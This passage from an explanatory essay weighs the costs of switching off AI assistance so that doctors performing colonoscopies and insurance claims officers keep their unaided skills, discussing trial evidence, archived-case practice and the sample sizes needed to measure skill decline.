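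Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 100 of them. If the AI raises the detection rate by 4.9 percentage points, about five patients will leave with an adenoma that it would have helped the doctor find. Now suppose the AI also fails unexpectedly in 20 of the other procedures, and regular practice prevents a six-point drop in doctors' unaided detection rate. The practice would help about one patient during those failures. To make up for the other four, it would have to raise detection in the remaining 880 procedures by about 0.4 points. It might do this by keeping doctors alert to growths that the AI misses, but nobody has shown that it does.

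Working unaided sacrifices less where AI adds little. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found no significant increase in the detection rate with AI at centres that already found many adenomas, though AI seemed to help junior doctors. Zhou's hospital found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it, and stopped using the system after three months.

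Even where AI finds more adenomas, patients may not benefit in proportion. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that many of the extra adenomas are tiny, that doctors using AI remove 11–39% more harmless polyps, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI may even distract doctors from serious growths. They base this on the Japanese study, in which doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The Japanese team replies that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across and would have been hard to miss with or without AI, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching didn't capture. This explanation is more convincing, but it also makes the comparison between the two groups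 less reliable than it looked.

If an insurer switched the AI off only for small, simple claims to limit the cost, the officer would practise on the claims she is least likely to get wrong and lose practice on the complicated ones for which the insurer needs her judgement.

### Simulated and archived cases

Using old claims avoids this problem because nobody's payment depends on the answer. The insurer could remove the AI's recommendation from a settled claim and ask the officer to decide it again. It could choose frauds and unusual policies that she might otherwise see once a year, and give every officer the same set. It could also correct mistakes while she still remembers her reasoning. The insurer should use claims from before it introduced the AI, or have experts review the answers, because later decisions may repeat the AI's errors.

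Archived claims also measure skill more efficiently than live ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one officer's unaided accuracy from 90% to 80%, the insurer would need about 200 claims with known answers in each period. At two a day, which is 5% of her work, each period would take 100 working days.

Practice on old cases may preserve only part of the skill. A doctor can practise spotting adenomas in recorded videos, but someone else has already steered the camera and decided where to look. Similarly, an archived claim contains the questions another officer thought to ask, so it may reveal that the claimant's story needed a phone call before the person practising has a chance to notice. Simulators with a patient or claimant who responds would be closer to real work but would cost more.

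On live claims, the officer can decide alone, and the software can then compare her decision with the AI's before the insurer pays anything. The claimant still benefits from the AI, whereas a colonoscopy patient would need a second examination to get the same benefit. But the officer may try less hard if she knows that the AI will check her work. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. The insurer could test for this effect by comparing her decisions on checked live claims with her decisions on archived claims of similar difficulty that she knows the AI won't check.
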